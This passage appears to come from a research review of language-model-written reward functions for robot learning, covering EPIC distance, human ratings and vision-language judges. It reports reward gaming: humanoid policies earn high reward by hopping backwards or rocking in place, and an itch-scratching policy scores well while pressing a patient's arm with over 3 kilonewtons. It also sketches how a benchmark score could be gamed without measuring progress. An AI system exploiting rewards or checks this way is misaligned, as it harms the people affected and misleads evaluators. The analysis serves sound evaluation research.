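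Earlier papers showed signs of this. Ma and colleagues found that most of the rewards that beat the human-written ones correlated only weakly with them, and a few of the better ones correlated negatively. They reported correlations rather than EPIC distances, so harmless shaping could account for part of the difference. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a model-written reward that outperformed the human-designed reward of GT Sophy, a racing agent. When the researchers adjusted the weights in the other model-written rewards to match this one, the average correlation rose to nearly 1, which suggests that the programs combined much the same terms with different weights. *A Bird's-Eye View* similarly explains the small gains in later rounds by noting that most programs are weighted sums and that revision mainly changes the weights.

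### What the scores and the videos missed

Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully the robot completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how *natural* the behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched how they expected the robot to do the task. Besides Meta-World and MuJoCo, the clips covered Assistax, where a robot arm helps a patient, and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl.

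| Suite | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The correlations are weak on both Assistax and HumanoidBench, but the averages suggest different causes. On Assistax, the raters' average was higher than the benchmark's. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away for them to see whether the tool touched the right place. On HumanoidBench, the raters' average was much lower than the benchmark's, because the reference reward gives credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that they didn't regard as walking or crawling.

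Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of reinforcement learning, the researchers scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The walking reward multiplies terms for posture, speed near one metre per second and low effort, and a policy can apparently satisfy all of these without taking a normal step.

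On Assistax, a policy that had to scratch a patient's itch also earned at least 75% of the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The force is hard to see in a video but easy to read from the simulator. The policy also scored poorly on Assistax's second reward, which represents human preferences. So a rollout could reveal this fault, provided the tester measured force or used the second reward.

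The study had only two raters. Both had co-written it and knew its purpose, though they didn't know which method had produced each clip. On the clips they both rated, the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what most people would find natural on Meta-World or Assistax. The HumanoidBench result is firmer, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings there were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. The force measurement doesn't depend on the raters.

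Some of the methods use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge the policies. On poor policies, the study's judge, also Claude Opus 5, was about as close to the benchmark as the human raters. On high-scoring policies, its average deviation was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. Such a judge becomes less able to pick the best policy as the policies improve. The researchers also discovered, only by looking at the clips themselves, that the judge had scored some in which the camera hid the outcome.

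Other 2026 papers report similar weaknesses:

- *RoboReward* (2026) finds that such models reward robot tasks far less adequately than they handle images or text.
- *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a plain yes or no passed too many failed runs. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" greatly reduced these false positives on 40 hand-labelled runs.
- *Large Reward Models* (2026) measures how well a judge separates completed tasks from uncompleted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.795 on runs from policies refined by reinforcement learning but only 0.660 on runs from the policies before that refinement.

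A weak judge can still guide a search. *A Bird's-Eye View* introduces two new methods that differ only in how they rank candidates, one using the benchmark's own signals and the other using the vision-language judge. These came first and second among the methods compared. But the comparison used benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether either method produced the behaviour people wanted.

### Why distance did not predict the score

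EPIC's theorem gives only an upper bound on regret, so a reward at a distance of 0.3 can lead to a better policy than one at 0.2. The theorem is consistent with both the null result and Gleave and colleagues' finding that distance did separate good rewards from bad ones in the maze, so it can't explain why the two results differ.

One difference is the range of rewards. The maze experiment had two learned rewards within 0.07 of the true reward and two beyond 0.57. The 2026 analysis included only the winner of each round, and on Meta-World nearly all the averages lay between about 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose that distance and score have a correlation of 0.7 in size across good and bad rewards together, and that distances among the winners vary only a fifth as much. The standard formula for a narrowed range then gives a correlation among the winners of

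0.7 × 0.2 / √(1 − 0.7² + 0.7² × 0.2²) ≈ 0.19

Even a useful distance could look nearly useless in such a sample. The correlation would probably have been stronger if the researchers had also trained policies on the random rewards. They had the same problem with a simpler check they used while developing their new methods, which tested whether each candidate reward function gave a scripted expert more reward than a random policy. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed, so the check couldn't help choose among them.

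The Meta-World score also had little room to vary. The existing methods had reached the ceiling on six of the ten tasks, and ties pull a rank correlation towards zero. Pooling the tasks can also hide relationships, since correlations on single tasks were as strong as 0.4, some positive and some negative. But ceilings can't explain the result on MuJoCo, where the scores measure how far the robot travelled or how close it came to its target.

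Differences in how easily the rewards train are a more general explanation. Ma and colleagues define the goal of reward design as finding

R* = the reward R that maximises F(A(R))

Here A is the training procedure, which turns a reward R into a policy, and F is the score of that policy. Two rewards with the same best policies can have very different values of F(A(R)) if training stops before it finds those policies. EPIC is designed to ignore shaping, one of the main ways to make a reward easier to train on. A language model that adds helpful shaping can therefore raise the score a great deal without changing the EPIC distance.

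The design of the 2026 experiment made ease of training matter more. The researchers trained the Meta-World and MuJoCo policies for a million steps with an ordinary version of PPO. They chose this modest set-up because a stronger algorithm solves several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward. They also found that scores improved when they kept the version of a policy that had earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version. The same reward therefore produced better and worse policies during a single run, so part of the variation in scores came from training. In RDA, one of the four methods, each new policy started from the best earlier policy, so its score reflects the earlier rewards as well as the current one. The same is true of the scores of McKinney and colleagues' samplers.

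The distances could also have missed real differences because they were measured on transitions from policies that were already good, which include little of the bad behaviour that a new policy starts with. When Tien and colleagues measured distance on transitions from policy training instead, the order of two rewards reversed. Even so, the transitions from competent policies varied enough to separate the written rewards from random ones.

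The flaws that the raters found in the reference rewards are a less likely cause, because the researchers computed EPIC only on Meta-World and MuJoCo, and the clearest flaws were on the other two suites. Meta-World has a milder mismatch between the score and the reference. The benchmark counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the goal at any single step, while the reference reward gives credit at every step for reaching, grasping and placing, so a reward can lead to a good score and still differ from the reference. On the MuJoCo running tasks, the score and the reference are closer, since the score is forward distance and the reference mainly rewards forward speed.

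The published results can't separate ease of training from coverage, but two further experiments could:

- Keep the rewards and distances, and train new policies for longer or with a second algorithm. If smaller distances then go with higher scores, ease of training had hidden the relationship.
- Keep the rewards and scores, and recompute the distances on transitions from early in training. If a relationship appears, the original coverage was at fault.

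The second experiment needs no new training if the transitions are still available. The researchers also recorded each policy's return under its own reward and under the reference at up to 20 points during most training runs. Using each written reward to score a policy trained on the reference would show whether a low score came from the reward or from failed training, as it did for Tien and colleagues.

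A better reference might not be a better target for the search either, because people often want something the score doesn't measure. Ma and colleagues had a person describe how a simulated humanoid should change its running, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. The new policy ran a little slower but more stably. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the policy with the best score.

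### A benchmark that uses distance as its score

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified EPIC distance as the main score of a benchmark called RewardPrediction. The benchmark contains 2,454 runs from five text-based environments, with tasks that include household chores, science experiments and block stacking. After each step, a program must estimate how close the agent is to its goal.

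In an expert run of T steps, step t gets the label t/T. For example, if an expert takes six steps to put a hot potato on the dining table and picks the potato up in the second, that step gets 2/6, or 0.33. Each successful run is paired with a failed run in which an agent acts at random, and nearly all steps in the failed run get zero.

The simplification comes from Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a reward depends only on the next state, and let m be its average over states. EPIC's canonical form is then

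R(s′) + γm − m − γm = R(s′) − m

Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the EPIC distance between two such rewards is the Pearson distance between their original values. The intended reward in the A/B/C example is one such reward.

The simplified formula needs no averages over random transitions, but it doesn't remove shaping. A shaping term depends on the state the agent leaves, so a shaped reward breaks the assumption, and the formula counts harmless shaping as error. The benchmark's labels also break the assumption. An agent that finds the potato after a longer search may be in the same state as the expert, but t/T gives that state a different value. The score is best understood as measuring how well the predictions correlate with the labels, without EPIC's guarantee about regret.

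Failed runs cause a further problem because their labels are constant, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. The published numbers fit a calculation that combines each failed run with its successful partner. For example, one baseline predicts t/T for every run. In a combined pair of long runs, its correlation with the labels is 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.53. With four steps per run, the distance is 0.56. The published average for this baseline is 0.540, which lies between the two.

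If that is how the benchmark works, a program could score well without measuring progress. For example, a program that gives 1 to every step of a successful run and 0 to every step of a failed one would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the labels in long runs. That is a distance of 0.34, close to the 0.322 scored by the best language-model judge in the paper. But the program wouldn't help an agent choose its next move, because it gives every step along the right path the same value.

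### Whether lower distance improved planning

Shen and colleagues' own method, StateFactory, uses a language model to list the objects in a scene and their attributes, such as where a mug is and whether it is hot. It does the same for the goal and then scores how similar the two lists are. Its average distance of 0.297 was lower than the judge's, although the judge did better in two of the five environments. A smaller model trained on all five environments reached 0.282. When the researchers trained such models on one environment and tested them on the others, the error rose by 138% on average.

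They then added StateFactory to ReAct, an agent that uses a language model to reason and act in turn.

| Environment | StateFactory's distance | Success, ReAct alone | Success with StateFactory | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (household chores) | 0.285 | 34.3% | 56.0% | 33% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 0.288 | 22.6% | 35.0% | 16% |
| BlocksWorld (stacking) | 0.427 | 85.0% | 93.0% | 53% |

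StateFactory helped in all three environments. The gain in percentage points was largest in the environment with the smallest distance. But ReAct already succeeded so often in BlocksWorld that it had little room to improve, and the environment with the largest distance improved most when measured by the share of failures removed. The three environments differ too much in difficulty to show whether distance matters.

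The comparison also changed more than the reward. The new agent first narrowed the possible actions to three or five, then considered the likely result of each, and either step could help by itself. Testing whether lower distance leads to better planning would require running the same planner with several reward predictors. The researchers could have used the versions of StateFactory built on different language models, which had distances from 0.30 to 0.58. The language-model judge would also have been a useful predictor to test in BlocksWorld, where its distance of 0.363 was lower than StateFactory's.

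There is reason to doubt a close link, because the planner uses the change in the score:

Score(next state) − Score(current state) − a penalty for repetition

Apart from the penalty, this is potential shaping without a discount, the part of a reward that EPIC is designed to discard. It helps the agent choose because the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose moving a red block onto an orange one takes four steps, labeled 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a program predicts 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 and 1. The correlation is 0.89 and the distance is 0.23, better than StateFactory's average. But the third step, picking up the red block, lowers the predicted score by 0.1, so the agent may avoid a move it has to make.

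Rocamonde and colleagues compared four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, as rewards for teaching a simulated humanoid to kneel. No reward for kneeling existed, so a person labelled images as kneeling or not, and these labels served as the reference. The larger the version of CLIP, the smaller its distance from the labels. The trained policies succeeded 0% of the time with each of the three smaller versions and 100% of the time with the largest. The distance therefore ranked the largest version first, but its steady decrease could not be used to predict the size at which training would begin to work. The success rates came from only two training seeds per version.
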